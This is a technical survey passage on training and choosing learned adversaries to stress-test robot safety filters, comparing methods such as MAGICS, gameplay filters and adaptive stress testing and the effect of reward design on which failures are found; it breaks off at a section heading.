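When two networks learn against each other, each improvement by one changes the problem for the other, so training can oscillate and may never converge. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) changes the updates to prevent this. It treats training as a game with a fixed order of play, in which the critic leads, the controller follows and the disturbance moves last.

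In MAGICS, the disturbance has a higher learning rate than the controller, so it stays close to a best response while the controller changes slowly. The critic's update includes the direct effect of its weights on its error, as an ordinary update does, and also their indirect effect through the controller and disturbance policies. With an approximation of this extra term, a critic update takes about 1.8 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

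Wang and colleagues prove, under technical assumptions, that these updates converge to an equilibrium if training starts close enough to one. The equilibrium is local, so small changes to the disturbance network cannot make its disturbances more damaging. A very different strategy might still do more damage, which is more worrying for a tester.

MAGICS did not always produce the more damaging adversary either. On a simulated pendulum, a conventionally trained controller won 60% of its games against the MAGICS disturbance and 53% against the disturbance it had trained against. With a different underlying learning algorithm, the figures were 61% and 80%, so the MAGICS disturbance was much more damaging in that case.

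The hardware trial used a four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2 with a 36-dimensional state. Wang and colleagues trained one fallback policy with MAGICS and another with ISAACS, both against simulated forces of up to 50 N. They paired each policy with a filter that monitored the critic's value, and a person tugged the robot on a rope. The MAGICS robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds under a peak force above 120 N. The ISAACS robot fell under a peak force below 120 N. The MAGICS result is encouraging because the policy had not trained against forces that large or against a person. But a person's pulls vary, and two runs are too few to tell whether the policies or the pulls caused the different outcomes.

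### The adversary inside the filter

The region-based filter for the race car becomes too slow for a machine with 36 state variables. Nguyen and colleagues accepted the risk that Hsu and colleagues had avoided and let the learned disturbance stand in for all possible ones. Their *gameplay filter* runs a short simulated game on board the robot before it decides whether to pass a command:

1. It copies the robot's current state into a simulator.
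2. It applies the task policy's command for the first step and the fallback policy's commands after that, while the learned disturbance attacks throughout.
3. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without touching the failure set, the task policy keeps control.
4. If it falls, or does not reach the stance within 300 steps, the fallback policy takes over.

This loop ran about 35 times a second on a Spirit 40, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. Nguyen and colleagues compared the loop with a filter that only checks the learned critic and with the walking controller with no filter. In one set of trials, a person tugged the robot with a rope, and in the other, the robot crossed uneven ground that had not appeared in training.

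| System | Safe runs, tugging | Safe runs, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Critic filter | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Nguyen and colleagues also used a rope to pull on robots running only a safety policy. The policy trained in the game against the disturbance withstood every pull, with peak forces of 100 to 150 N depending on the direction. A policy trained with random forces gave way at 43 N from one side. They attribute this to random forces rarely matching the worst combination of strength, place and direction, and doing so less often the more numbers it takes to describe a disturbance. However, a policy that only held a fixed stance withstood 140 to 174 N, so resisting a rope may not be a very demanding test of a learned policy.

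### New adversaries against finished filters

The simulation study in the same paper directly tests what a learned adversary can do to a filtered system. Nguyen and colleagues froze four systems and trained a separate adversary against each. The systems were the fallback policy alone, the walking controller alone, and the walking controller behind each of the two filters. The simulated game inside the gameplay filter depends only on the robot's current state, so the filter could be a fixed part of the adversary's environment. Each adversary then attacked all four systems with forces of 50 N on the robot's body.

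| Safe rate of | Adversary trained on fallback | Adversary trained on walking controller | Adversary trained on gameplay filter | Adversary trained on critic filter | Random forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 37% | 38% | 17% | 44% | 85–88% |
| Walking controller alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Gameplay filter | 42% | 35% | 3% | 45% | 84–89% |
| Critic filter | 37% | 34% | 10% | 44% | 86% |

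The gameplay filter kept the robot safe in at least 84% of runs under random forces, 42% under an adversary trained against its fallback policy, and 3% under an adversary trained against the filter itself. Testing the filter only with the disturbance agent from its own construction would therefore have greatly overstated its safety.

The best available estimate of each system's safe rate against a best response is its lowest rate against any of the adversaries: 17% for the fallback policy alone, 10% for the critic filter and 3% for the gameplay filter. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gameplay filter has a higher safe rate than the other systems, but this is true only against some of the adversaries. The comparison is slightly unfair to the filters, because they let the robot walk while the fallback policy only has to keep it upright.

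In the critic filter's row, the adversary trained against that filter left it safe in 44% of runs, while the one trained against the gameplay filter left it safe in only 10%. Training against the critic filter itself therefore missed a much more damaging strategy. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a robust opponent forces its adversary to become stronger, but an unlucky training run could also explain the result. A single training run that finds few failures is weak evidence that a filter is safe, and it takes little effort to also test a new filter against adversaries from other projects.

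### Why the training partner is the wrong tester

ISAACS and MAGICS train the disturbance to defeat the fallback policy. The filtered system behaves differently from the fallback policy alone, because the task policy controls it most of the time.

The disturbance network trains in the states that the fallback policy visits, and its output in other states is close to guesswork. If the fallback policy always braces the robot's legs early, the network never trains on a robot in mid-stride. The best attack in a given state may also depend on what the robot is about to do. A sideways shove might be the most damaging attack on a robot that is about to widen its stance, while a robot about to lift a leg might be easier to topple towards that leg.

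Two filters from 2026 address the problem by training the disturbance further. The first is the robust Q-CBF of Oh and colleagues, which turns the learned game into a barrier condition. They prove that the exact value function V is a valid barrier for the largest defensible set. The filter then chooses the permitted command closest to the requested one, subject to

min over w of Q(x, u, w) ≥ β(V(x))

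where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. If β(r) = 0.9r, for example, the filter may give up at most a tenth of the current value in one step. Earlier robust barriers needed the machine's equations of motion at this point. The Q-CBF needs only the learned networks, so it also works for a machine that exists only as a simulator.

Searching for the worst w for every candidate command would take too long on a robot, so a disturbance network predicts it. This network has to be accurate for any command the filter considers, including ones the fallback policy would never issue. Oh and colleagues therefore freeze the critic and collect controllers from different stages of several training runs. They sample states and commands from all of these controllers and train the disturbance network to find the push that the critic rates worst in each case.

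The second filter appears in *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which also retrains the disturbance. The paper explains that a disturbance that approximates the worst response to the fallback policy may not do so for the filtered policy. Retraining gives the disturbance much broader experience but does not make it a best response to the filtered system. For that, the adversary would have to play against the filtered system in the simulator, as Nguyen and colleagues' adversaries did. The retrained disturbance instead minimises the critic's prediction, so training does not favour a push that the critic wrongly rates as harmless.

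### Fifty trials without a fall

Oh and colleagues tested the Q-CBF on a simulated Go2 whose task was to walk across a room. The adversary could apply up to 50 N in any direction at any point on the torso, and a trial counted as a failure if a corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 trials, the safe rate was 100% with the Q-CBF, 38% with a switching filter and 16% with no filter.

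The switching filter also chattered so much that the robot made little progress. Oh and colleagues attributed the robot's falls under this filter to late intervention, which leaves no room to recover from a small error in the critic.

This test's weakness is that the disturbance network that pushed the robot was the same one the Q-CBF uses to predict the worst case. At each step, the filter in effect checked its command against the push that was about to come. It could still have failed if the critic had misjudged the result of that push or if no command had satisfied the condition. But the trials did not test whether the filter's worst-case prediction was right. The accompanying robustness proof does not establish this either, because it covers only disturbance networks whose weights are close to those of the trained one.

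A best response would do at least as much damage as this adversary, so the switching filter's success rate against it would be at most 38%, but the Q-CBF's 100% sets no such limit. The Q-CBF's 50 successes in a row show with 95% confidence that this particular adversary causes a fall in less than about 6% of trials. Oh and colleagues did not train a separate adversary against their finished system. The gameplay filter's drop from 42% to 3% shows how large a difference a new adversary can make, but that was a different filter on a different robot, so it does not predict what a new adversary would do to the Q-CBF.

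Their other experiment came closer to doing so. It used a pendulum that a motor keeps upright and counted a tilt of more than 60° from vertical as a failure. The pendulum has only two state variables, so a grid of its states is practical. Oh and colleagues compared the Q-CBF with two hand-designed barriers. For each filter, they recorded the filtered system's command in every grid cell and computed the most damaging disturbance against those exact commands. They then started 20 runs near the edge of each filter's safe set, and none of the 60 runs failed.

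The adversary here was a best response to the filtered system, up to the accuracy of the grid, and did not depend on the filter's own predictions. This makes it a much better test, although the machine is far simpler. The Q-CBF also had the hardest task of the three, because its safe set was the largest and its runs started closest to danger. One of the hand-designed barriers passed even though it is not valid for a motor of limited strength. That barrier's safe set reaches only about 17° from vertical, so the pendulum could go well past it before the run counted as a failure.

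### Jumping a gap and playing an opponent

A filter that only avoids failure can keep a robot safe by holding it in place. *Winning a Won Game* adds a task to the game, requiring the robot to reach a target and then stay inside it safely. The method first learns a value function for staying safely in the target indefinitely, then one for reaching a state from which that is possible.

The robot had to jump across a 25 cm gap under a disturbance of up to 30 N, with a controller that could only walk. It crossed, landed and stayed safe in 86.9% of 1,000 simulated episodes. With a filter that only avoided failure, it succeeded in 0.7% of episodes, although it stayed safe in 85.6%. The filter again used the retrained disturbance to predict the attack, and the same disturbance attacked the robot in the test. This time the filter failed in about 13% of episodes, but the jump is hard enough that some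 of those falls may have had little to do with the disturbance. A second experiment, with simulated racing cars, included no disturbance, so its 98% safe rate over 1,000 races is not evidence of robustness to an adversary.

The opponent can also be another robot. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have two Go2 robots play a touchdown game on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot tries to reach the other's line, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues first train a filter with MAGICS, treating the opponent as the disturbance. They then train the playing policy with the filter in place, so that the policy learns how the filter will alter its commands.

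They measure the result by *exploitability*, the difference between the score a policy would get in perfect play and its score against its strongest opponent. They prove that perfect filters make zero exploitability achievable if both players make only safe moves. In the experiments, the policy's strongest opponent won 11 percentage points more games than it lost. For the other eight methods, this margin was between 54 and 75 points.

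However, that opponent came from the nine methods under comparison. Unlike Gleave and colleagues, Wu and colleagues did not train a new opponent to beat the finished policy, so 11 points is only a lower limit on the policy's exploitability.

Adding the same filter to the other methods after training raised their safe rates by up to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by no more than about 7 points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to policies that keep outputting unsafe moves because they never learned to work with a filter. An adversary might exploit this mismatch by provoking filter interventions that make the robot lose without falling.

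The robot played 20 rounds against a human opponent from outside the pool, who used strategies the robot had not met in training. In its ten rounds as attacker, it scored in seven and stayed within its safety limits in eight. In its ten rounds as defender, it held the human off in seven and stayed within those limits in nine.

### Disturbances in a learned world

All these games need a simulator that specifies what the disturbance can do. This is difficult to build for tasks such as sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, where the outcome depends on how oily the spatula is. For such tasks, engineers can train a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recorded camera images and actions to predict what will happen next. It represents each situation as a list of numbers, the *latent state*, which has no obvious physical meaning, so engineers can't define the disturbance as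 a force of at most 50 N.

In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) let the adversary change the world model's prediction instead of applying a push. The model predicts a range of possible next states, and the adversary shifts that range towards bad outcomes. The game and its Isaacs equation otherwise stay the same.

Keeping the adversary realistic is difficult. If it has too much freedom, it produces impossible events, and the filter becomes far too conservative. Seo and Bajcsy impose two limits. The altered prediction must stay statistically close to the original, and the states it leads to must resemble states in the recorded data. They set both thresholds using recordings held out from training, so that each limit would admit at least 99% of comparable new recordings in full.

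They tested the method on a simulated car whose steering sometimes reversed without warning. The worst case was known, so they could compare each filter with the correct answer. In 1,000 test drives, half of which would fail under the worst disturbance, a filter that relied on the model's ordinary predictions let 11.4% end in failure, and the filter trained against the latent disturbance let through 3.8%. When the disturbance shifted the car's position instead, the first filter let through 21.8% and the second 2.1%. A method that needs less computation, which draws ten predictions and assumes the worst of them, let through 3.4% in that second case. But it also classed 16% of the safe states as unsafe, compared with 2% for the filter trained against the latent disturbance.

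On a real robot arm, the same approach cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%. These figures measure how well the adversary trains a filter. Using it as a tester would be riskier. A failure it finds inside the world model may be an error in the model, and because the adversary is limited to familiar states, it cannot find hazards that the recordings never captured.

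## What the adversary is rewarded for

In the previous section's games, the payoff was the smallest safety margin during the run. An engineer testing a finished system can choose a different reward, and training then pushes the adversary towards the failures that score highest. Most experiments that compare rewards used controllers without a safety filter, so they are good evidence of how a reward steers a search but not of how often filtered systems fail.

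### Four runs of a drone

Let g be the safety margin, sₜ the state at step t and wₜ the disturbance. Three simple rewards are:

- **Violation reward:** 1 at the first step where g(sₜ) < 0, and 0 at every other step.
- **Summed cost:** Σ c(sₜ), where c is 1 inside the failure set and 0 outside it.
- **Margin reward:** −min g(sₜ) over the run, paid once at the end.

The AST reward is more complicated. It pays for a failure but charges for every unlikely disturbance on the way there.

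Suppose a drone must stay out of a no-fly zone, the adversary controls the wind, and each episode lasts a minute whatever happens. The numbers below are invented. The summed cost is in seconds and the margin is in metres.

| Run | Violation reward | Summed cost | Margin reward | AST reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent gust, 3 m inside for 2 seconds | 1 | 2 | 3 | −40 |
| Steady wind, 0.5 m inside for 20 seconds | 1 | 20 | 0.5 | −25 |
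| Light gust, 0.1 m inside for 1 second | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −8 |
| Near miss, 0.2 m outside | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | about −10,000 |

The margin reward is highest for the violent gust, the summed cost for the steady wind, and the AST reward for the light gust. The violation reward is the same for all three failures, except that discounting makes it larger for earlier ones. These differences shrink in collision tests, where the episode usually ends at the first contact. The summed cost is then the same as the violation reward, and the margin reward can be larger only for faster impacts, which carry the machine further into the obstacle in the last step.

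Some requirements concern more than one moment, such as "whenever the gap falls below 10 m, the car must start braking within a second". Engineers write them in *temporal logic*, a formal language for rules about time. Each rule has a *robustness* value, which is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. The calculation gives each elementary condition a margin, then takes the smallest margin for "and" and "always" and the largest for "or" and "eventually". The rule "always stay outside the failure set" therefore has robustness min g(sₜ), and an adversary rewarded with minus the robustness earns exactly the margin reward. Rules that relate different moments also let the adversary search for failures such as a late reaction, which can't be detected from a single state.

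When a rule combines different quantities, its robustness depends on the units used to measure them. Suppose the rule is "always keep a gap of at least 2 m and a speed of at most 30 m/s", and in one run the smallest gap is 5 m and the highest speed is 29 m/s. The margins are 3 and 1, so the robustness is 1 and only a change in speed can improve the adversary's reward. If the engineer measures speed in km/h instead, the speed margin becomes 3.6, the robustness becomes 3, and the adversary gains only by closing the gap. Dividing each margin by a typical value for that quantity removes the dependence on units, but the engineer still has to decide what is typical.

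### The most likely failure

AST starts from a constrained problem. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* defines it as finding the most probable run that ends in the failure set. To turn this into something a reinforcement-learning algorithm can solve, the adversary receives

- 0 when the run reaches the failure set,
- −α − βf(s) when time runs out without a failure, and
- log P(wₜ | sₜ) at every other step.

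P is the probability of the disturbance under a model of normal conditions, so its logarithm is close to zero for an ordinary disturbance and very negative for a very unlikely one. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total over a failing run measures how likely that run is. The constant α is large enough that any failure scores higher than any safe run; it is 10,000 in one example, with a pole balanced on a cart. The optional term f(s) measures how far the final state was from a failure. The paper's printed formula has the opposite sign on the logarithm, which would reward unlikely disturbances instead of likely ones.

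The likelihood has a simple physical meaning if the disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability density of a sequence w₁, …, wₙ is the product of n identical bell curves, and its logarithm is

log P = −n log(σ√(2π)) − (1/(2σ²)) Σ wₜ²

The first term is the same for every sequence of n disturbances, and the second is largest when Σ wₜ² is smallest. The most likely failure is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squared disturbances. Morimoto and Doya also penalised their disturber in proportion to the square of its disturbances.

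The cart example shows what this favours. The cart is 5 m from the wall and moving towards it at 6 m/s. The filter has just applied full braking, and the adversary picks a push every tenth of a second. Each of the first three pushes below is just enough to make the cart reach the wall.

| Push towards the wall | Sum of squares | Sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.6 m/s² and fades evenly to zero over 1.6 seconds | 2.0 | 4.9 |
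| Constant 0.4 m/s² | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 m/s² for 0.37 seconds, then nothing | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 m/s² until impact | 11.8 | 11.8 |

An early push is more effective because the speed it adds carries the cart forward for longer, so in the most likely crash the push starts at its strongest and then fades. If σ is 0.3 m/s², this fading push is almost 50 times as likely as the constant one. A violation reward would give the adversary no incentive to find the fading push and, with discounting, would train it to push at full strength throughout.

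The last column matters because some AST experiments use a slightly different penalty. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) penalizes the adversary by the Mahalanobis distance of each action, which for a single push is its unsquared size in standard deviations. The short, hard shove then causes a crash with the lowest total penalty. Under the bell curve, that shove is much less likely than the fading push, so the best-scoring failure need not be the most likely one.

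*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* argues that knowing the most likely failure gives a bound, since every other failure is at most as likely. If the search found the most likely failure, this bounds the probability of each individual failure, but not the total probability of failure, because many less likely failures can together be more probable than the most likely one. The result also depends on the disturbance model. Real wind tends to persist from one moment to the next, so a model with independent gusts makes a long, steady wind look far less likely than it is.

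### When nothing ever fails

The violation reward matches the tester's goal most directly, but a good filter makes it almost useless for learning. Early in training, the adversary acts more or less at random. If random disturbances cause a failure in one episode in 100,000, an adversary that trains for 10,000 episodes has a 90% chance of never seeing one. Every return is then zero, the critic correctly predicts zero everywhere, and no action does better than expected, so the updates contain no information about which disturbances are more dangerous. Better filters make failures rarer, so the signal is weakest for the systems that most need a thorough search.

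*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) gives the example of Cart Pole, a standard balancing task in which every successful test returns the same reward. The reward can't distinguish a test in which the pole nearly fell from one in which it barely moved, so the paper's method ignores it. The method starts with the hardest settings and uses the locations of known failures to choose where to test next. This can work when failures cluster, but it needs a first failure to start from.

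The likelihood term in AST does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Koren and Kochenderfer point out that a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely events, so rewarding likely actions may lead the adversary away from failures. Until it finds a failure, the adversary earns the most reward by taking likely actions.

A margin reward lets the adversary learn from attacks that do not cause a crash. For example, a steady push of 0.2 m/s² reduces the cart's final distance from the wall from 0.5 m to 0.26 m.

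### Stuck at near misses

An adversary rewarded for reducing the safety margin may learn a way to do so that never causes a failure. In the experiment by Kuutti and colleagues, the lead car caused collisions by opening a gap, so that the car behind sped up, and then braking. Suppose that driving slowly just ahead of the other car brings the smallest gap down to 1 m, that opening a small gap before braking brings it down only to 2 m, and that opening a large gap before braking causes a crash. An adversary that has learned to drive slowly just ahead gets less reward when it opens a small gap, so it may never try a large one. Filters make this more likely, because many of them let a machine come close to the boundary of the safe set and stop it there. The adversary then gets most of the available reward without finding a failure.

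Rewarding closeness at every step adds another problem, since the adversary can keep collecting the reward for as long as the run lasts. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) trains an adversarial car with such a reward. At each step inside the safe distance, the car receives a reward equal to the fraction by which it falls short of that distance, and a crash that counts as valid earns a bonus of 30. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, staying at half the safe distance for 20 more steps is worth about 6.4. A crash now with a one-in-five chance of being valid is worth at most 6, so an adversary in that position does better by staying close to the other car.

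Engineers can reward the adversary for progress toward a failure instead of closeness to it, a method called *potential-based shaping*. Let F(s) be a number that increases as a failure gets nearer, such as 1 divided by the distance to the obstacle. At each step the adversary receives γF(s′) − F(s), where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, moving from 5 m to 1 m gives a reward of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, staying at 1 m gives 0, and retreating to 5 m gives −0.8. Shaping speeds up learning, and because the intermediate values of F cancel in the discounted sum of rewards, it doesn't change which strategy is best, provided F is zero when the episode ends.

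*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of shaping to train a network that predicts crash risk from the current traffic situation. The shaping makes the prediction easier to learn, but the adversary maximises the sum of predicted risk over the whole run, so a long stretch of high risk can still score higher than a quick crash.

Recent work on ships shows how hard it is to tell whether a tester's reward is the reason it finds only near misses. The system under test was a ship with automatic collision avoidance, which has a similar purpose to a safety filter but no proof of safety. An earlier tester, EB-AST, used one adversarial ship and found only near-collisions. Its developers suggested adding more adversarial ships. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) did so in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, but also changed the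 reward. Their two adversarial ships receive 0 for a failure and otherwise a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the final distance. During a run, they also receive more reward for steering towards an interception and for avoiding sharp changes of course.

The new adversary caused collisions in 68 of the 100 encounters it had trained on, and the average over five training runs of 10 million steps was 66.8%. The collision-avoidance system was known to be unable to consider several threats at once, so the second ship may explain most of the improvement. An experiment with two ships and the old reward would have separated the effect of the second ship from that of the new reward.

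### Poor walking instead of falls

Pinto and colleagues gave their adversary the negative of the controller's reward. This is convenient because the reward already exists, and it makes the contest zero-sum. But a controller's reward usually measures how well it performs its task, with safety as only one part.

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for falls by attacking walking controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg. The controllers had no safety filter. In the simplest experiment, the robot walked forward at 0.4 m/s on flat ground while the adversary pushed its body sideways, forwards or backwards with up to 100 N along each axis. Four standard push tests of the same strength, including random pushes and short random impacts, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. An adversary rewarded only for causing a violation, in this case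 a fall, would have had almost nothing to learn from.

At every step, their adversary receives

−1 (while the robot has not failed) + 0.1 × tilt + 0.05 × (ωₓ² + ω_y²) + 5 × excess torque

Here tilt rises from −1 as the robot tips over, ωₓ and ω_y are the speeds at which the body rolls and pitches, and excess torque measures how far the motors exceed their limits. The first term penalizes the adversary for every further second the robot walks, and the other three reward it for signs of trouble before a fall. In the push experiment, the trained adversary made the robot fall every time. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, who could also alter the robot's steering commands, only three made it fall within five minutes.

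Shi and colleagues then changed the reward and trained new adversaries.

| Reward | Training iterations to converge | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the controller's reward | 320 | No |
| Without the −1 per step | 280 | No |
| Without tilt and shaking | 650 | Yes |
| Without excess torque | 720 | Yes |

The adversary with the negated reward made the robot follow its speed commands badly and strain its motors, but did not topple it. Shi and colleagues explain that a fall ends the episode with a reward of 0, while bad walking keeps producing penalties for the controller. If bad walking gives the controller a penalty of 0.5 per step and 200 steps remain, the adversary gains 100 if the robot stays on its feet and nothing if it falls.

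The third row has the same near-miss problem. An adversary rewarded only for tilting, shaking and straining the robot gets no more reward once the robot falls, so it has a reason to keep the robot unsteady but upright. The last two rows show that the extra terms mainly save time, since the adversary needed about three times as many iterations without them.

The reward weights also determined the type of failure. With only the reward of −1 per step, the adversary made the robot hit its own front leg. With a large weight on torque, it overloaded a knee motor. Both failures can damage the hardware, and a test that looked only for falls would have missed them.

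### Finding failures without a distance

Tilt and shaking are easy to measure on a walking robot, but on other systems nobody knows what an approaching failure looks like, so it would be useful to search for failures without such hints. Koren and Kochenderfer tried this with *Go-Explore*, an algorithm that had recently set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which random play almost never earns a point.

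Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached. In each round it picks one, returns there by replaying the actions that led to it, and explores at random from that point, so it doesn't have to rediscover a promising beginning every time. AST treats the simulator as a black box, so Koren and Kochenderfer indexed each place by its step number and a rounded version of its last action instead of by its state. Their version picked a place more often if it had seldom been visited or had led to high rewards.

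Koren and Kochenderfer tested a simulated car with a rule-based driver and no safety filter as it approached a crosswalk at 25 mph. The adversary controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. They compared Go-Explore with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences, and with a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning. Each method ran for 100 rounds with a batch size of 500.

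| Scenario | Distance term in the reward | Steps | Methods that found a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 50 | All three |
| Medium | No | 50 | Tree search, Go-Explore |
| Hard | No | 100 | Go-Explore |

In the easy scenario, deep reinforcement learning found a likelier collision than tree search or Go-Explore did. In the medium scenario it found none, and tree search found likelier collisions than Go-Explore. The hard scenario was the medium one with each time step halved, which changed only the number of decisions, and that was enough to make tree search fail.

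The hard scenario therefore supports the claim about long episodes well. The claim about the distance term is weaker, because the pedestrian was also 2 m further from the car's path in the medium scenario. In the easy scenario, the pedestrian's most ordinary behaviour led to a collision. Deep reinforcement learning may have failed in the medium scenario because the distance term was missing, because collisions had become rare, or both.

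A second phase found a more likely version of every collision the three methods had found. It trains a neural network from the last step of a known failure, then gradually moves the starting point back to the start of the run. Even a poorly trained adversary often succeeds near the end of a failing run, so the network gets a frequent signal from the beginning of training. This suggests a practical approach of using one algorithm to find any failure and another to find a more likely version of it.

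### Opponents with something to lose

An adversary that controls another car has an easy way to earn any crash reward, which is to drive into the tested car. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this by giving each opponent a personal reward for driving well. The opponent's reward at each step is

personal reward + α × adversarial reward

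where α is a weight. In a driving simulator, the personal reward was for staying near the centre of the road and arriving quickly. The tested car followed fixed rules and had no safety filter. It failed if it had an accident or arrived very late. The table gives the share of 1,000 episodes in which each car failed, with one opponent.

| Opponent's reward | Tested car failed | Opponent failed |
|---|---|---|
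| Personal only | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial only | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Both, simply added | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both, with the adversarial reward spread over the run | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| Wachi's full method | 78.1% | 2.8% |

The purely adversarial opponent rammed the other car. Adding a personal reward stopped the ramming but also almost all the failures, because the opponent was now rewarded often for driving well and very rarely for causing a failure. To fix this, Wachi waited for a failure and then divided the adversarial reward of 1 among the steps of that run, giving larger shares to steps when the cars were close. Near misses in a run without a failure earn nothing, which keeps the opponent from settling for them. The full method also stores failing runs separately and uses them in training more often than they occur.

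Another part of the method identifies which opponents contributed to a failure. This part should make no difference when there is only one opponent, but adding it raised the tested car's failure rate from 42.3% to 65.6%. Chance variation between training runs therefore probably explains some of the differences in the table, though the jump from 5.4% to 78.1% is too large to attribute to chance.

The opponents' low failure rate shows that they stopped sacrificing themselves, but not that the tested car could have escaped. In Wachi's example, the opponent makes the tested car hit a rock without touching anything itself, and an opponent that forces others off the road loses none of its personal reward.

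Humeniuk and colleagues instead give their adversary a bonus of 30 only if a set of temporal-logic rules classifies the crash as valid. A crash is invalid if the adversary cut in or braked at less than a safe distance, or accelerated into the tested car from behind. They tested two learned driving controllers, again without a filter, in a simple two-lane simulator. They allowed each method up to 4,000 test runs and repeated it at least ten times.

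A learned adversary rewarded for every crash found fewer valid crashes than an ordinary optimiser that fixed all of the adversary's actions in advance. When its reward included the validity rules, the learned adversary beat the optimiser on both controllers. Being able to react to the other car therefore gave the adversary an advantage only when its reward matched the failures that Humeniuk and colleagues wanted to count.

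### Crashes that nobody could have avoided

AST has the same difficulty, even though it prefers likely disturbances. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that AST often produced a pedestrian walking into the side of a passing car, or into one that had already stopped. They changed the reward using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules under which no collisions happen if everyone obeys them. A collision counted only if the tested car had broken the rules for more than a chosen fraction of the run.

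They trained one adversary with each reward and sampled 1,000 runs from each adversary. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, the car had broken the rules in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these collisions, false sensor readings kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly ahead, a fault an engineer can fix.

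This correction may also remove real failures. Under RSS, a car can be at fault only once the situation has become dangerous. A car that approaches a crowded crosswalk too fast and then brakes as hard as it can counts as having responded properly, although a more careful driver would have slowed down earlier. Corso and colleagues warn that the values chosen for braking and reaction time affect which failures the search finds.

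The rules in *Dynasto* have a similar side effect. Read literally, they discard a crash if the adversary accelerated behind the tested car in the same lane at any earlier time, even if the tested car caused the crash with a bad lane change ten seconds later.

More recent work tries to define an avoidable crash directly. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a crash as avoidable if, at some instant, the car had either 5 m of free space to one side or more than v²/13 + 1.5 m of clear road ahead, where v is its speed in m/s. At 13 m/s, the distance ahead must exceed 14.5 m. This test is easy to compute but very lenient. A crash at that speed passes if the car had 15 m of clear road at some instant, even if another vehicle then swerved in 2 m ahead. The paper therefore treats a pass as only weak evidence of a fault that engineers could correct.

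*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) requires proof that the car could have avoided the collision. The car must keep its original actions for a reaction time after the attack begins, and some drivable path from that point must avoid the collision. But the search for this path uses the attacker's future actions, which a real driver doesn't know. The paper therefore also checks whether a fixed braking response that doesn't use this information would have prevented the collision.

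Errors in the other direction are harder to notice because they leave no crash to inspect. *SaFeR* (2026) keeps its adversary within the states from which the best possible driver could still avoid a collision. The paper notes that these states are hard to find because the tested car usually follows one fixed policy, and a region inferred from its runs is only part of the true one. When this policy cannot avoid a collision from some state, the collision looks unavoidable, even if a better policy could escape. A search confined to the inferred region may therefore exclude the situations in which the tested car's weakness matters.

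Ruan and colleagues make this criticism of earlier methods and calculate avoidability from physics alone. They also drop the safety allowances in the RSS distances, because these would rule out many dangerous but escapable situations. Their adversary must keep the total feasibility score over a run above a threshold. Many easy moments can offset a few impossible ones in that total, so they also correct the adversary at individual steps when it comes close to creating an unavoidable crash. On a standard set of driving scenarios, this raised the collision rate by 6.2 percentage points. However, their calculation assumes instant reactions and maximum braking, so no real car could avoid some of the crashes it classifies as avoidable.

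Whether a crash counts as avoidable also depends on when the episode starts. In the cart example, the episode starts 5 m from the wall with the brakes fully on. The cart cannot brake any harder, so every crash the adversary causes from there is unavoidable, and any of these corrections would discard it if applied only to the episode. If the episode started 20 m from the wall, the same crash would count as avoidable, because a filter that braked earlier would have prevented it. An engineer who rewards only avoidable failures should therefore start episodes well before the filter intervenes.

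For a filter with a stated guarantee, whether a failure violates that guarantee is a better criterion than blame. A violation from a safe start, under disturbances the guarantee covers, refutes the guarantee for that system, whether or not a better controller could have avoided it. A crash under a stronger disturbance shows only how much the filter's assumptions leave out. Whether that disturbance is realistic is a question about how to set the adversary's limits.

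## Limits on how hard the adversary may push

An adversary that can push the cart at 10 m/s² will crash it from any distance, because the brakes supply only 4 m/s². No filter could prevent that crash, so an engineer who finds it learns nothing about the filter. Too strong a disturbance can also damage real hardware. *LiRA* (2024), which trains a legged robot against an adversary of adjustable strength, reports that one applied during debugging tipped the robot over and damaged its frame.

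### Inside and beyond the filter's assumptions

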